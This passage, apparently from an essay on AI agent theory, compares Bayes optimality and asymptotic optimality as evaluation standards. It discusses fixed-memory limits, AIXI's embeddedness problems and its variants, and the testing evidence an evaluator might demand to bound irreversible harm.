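Even without traps, an agent with a fixed amount of memory cannot be asymptotically optimal in some simple classes of environments. In one of the earlier examples, action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2, while action 1 gives nothing until some unknown step, after which it gives 1, or else gives nothing forever. An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep testing action 1, but less and less often, which requires an ever-growing record of how much time has passed. An agent with fixed memory has only finitely many internal states. As long as action 1 gives nothing, the agent will either stop testing for good and miss a late change, or keep testing at an average rate that does not fall to zero and keep losing reward.

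The Bayesian standard is easier to adapt. It can be restricted to programs that fit on the hardware, where the best program is one with the highest expected value under the prior. Such a program exists because only finitely many fit, but the developer may have no feasible way to find it. It may also act poorly after unlikely histories, because it uses its limited resources on likely ones. An evaluator who sees it make a bad choice can't easily tell whether its prior was wrong or it lacked the resources to calculate a better choice.

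### Agents that are part of their world

Both standards treat the agent as separate from its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but is not part of the game. Nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy. A real system runs on a computer that other people, and sometimes the system itself, can alter or switch off. The value $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ assumes that the agent keeps following $\pi$, so it may not describe what happens to such a system. The policy that attains the optimal value $V^{*}_{\mu}$ may also be impossible to run on the system's hardware.

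The assumption that the true environment belongs to the agent's class also becomes doubtful. AIXI considers only environments that are, in a precise sense, easier to compute than AIXI itself. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out, a world containing a second AIXI is therefore outside the class the first one considers. The theorems about what AIXI will learn then no longer apply. This affects both standards, because both assume that the true environment is in the class.

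One response is to let the agent predict its own actions the way it predicts everything else. Wyeth and Hutter study this variant, called joint AIXI, in a very simple world that returns each action as the next reward. They prove that for some sequences of actions, its predictions never settle on this pattern. No program can generate these sequences, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would choose one. Rescaling the predictions so that their probabilities add up to 1 fixes the problem in deterministic environments, but probably not in random ones.

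Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI a more promising version. It enlarges the class of environments to include agents like itself. This requires an extra computing device, which a program can approximate more closely the longer it runs. But reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computation, so it remains unclear how it would treat its own self-improvement. Wyeth and Hutter also discuss Self-AIXI, which plans only one step ahead and is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. These proposals make it more reasonable to assume that the class contains the true environment, but they do not yet provide a test for a system that runs on ordinary hardware.

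### What each side would ask of a developer

An evaluator who favours Bayes optimality would ask the developer to defend the prior that training has given the system. The developer would have to explain which situations the training included and how often, how long the episodes were, and how deployment will differ. The evaluator could then check whether the system still does well under other reasonable priors, including the evaluator's own.

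Simple tasks can also test whether the system acts sensibly on odds the evaluator gives it. If 20 steps remain and the repeatable button gives a reward with probability 0.1, the system should press it, but at 0.02 it should wait. It should press the irreversible button only if the probability of a reward is above 0.5. These tests cannot show which odds the system would assume if it were given none. According to *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, models trained only to predict text at least provide explicit probabilities, while reinforcement learning produces behaviour without showing the planning behind it.

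A defender of asymptotic optimality would ask for evidence that the system corrects its mistakes. The evaluator could swap labels, switch the most rewarding action halfway through a task, or leave useful information in an unexpected place, and then measure how long the system takes to detect this and how much reward it loses. Because unlimited exploration can be fatal, the defender should also ask for a limit on irreversible harm. The developer might let the system explore freely only in copies that can be restarted, restrict what it can do elsewhere, and have it ask for help in unfamiliar situations.

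Showing that the limit holds takes a lot of testing. If a system acts for 30,000 independent steps without causing a disaster, the evaluator can say with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is below about 1 in 10,000 per step. That still allows about 100 disasters in a million steps. To show with the same confidence that the total risk over a million steps is at most 1 per cent, the evaluator would need about 300 million steps without a disaster. This evidence is enough only if the test situations resemble those in deployment, so a developer who relies on it must also defend a judgement about which situations are likely.
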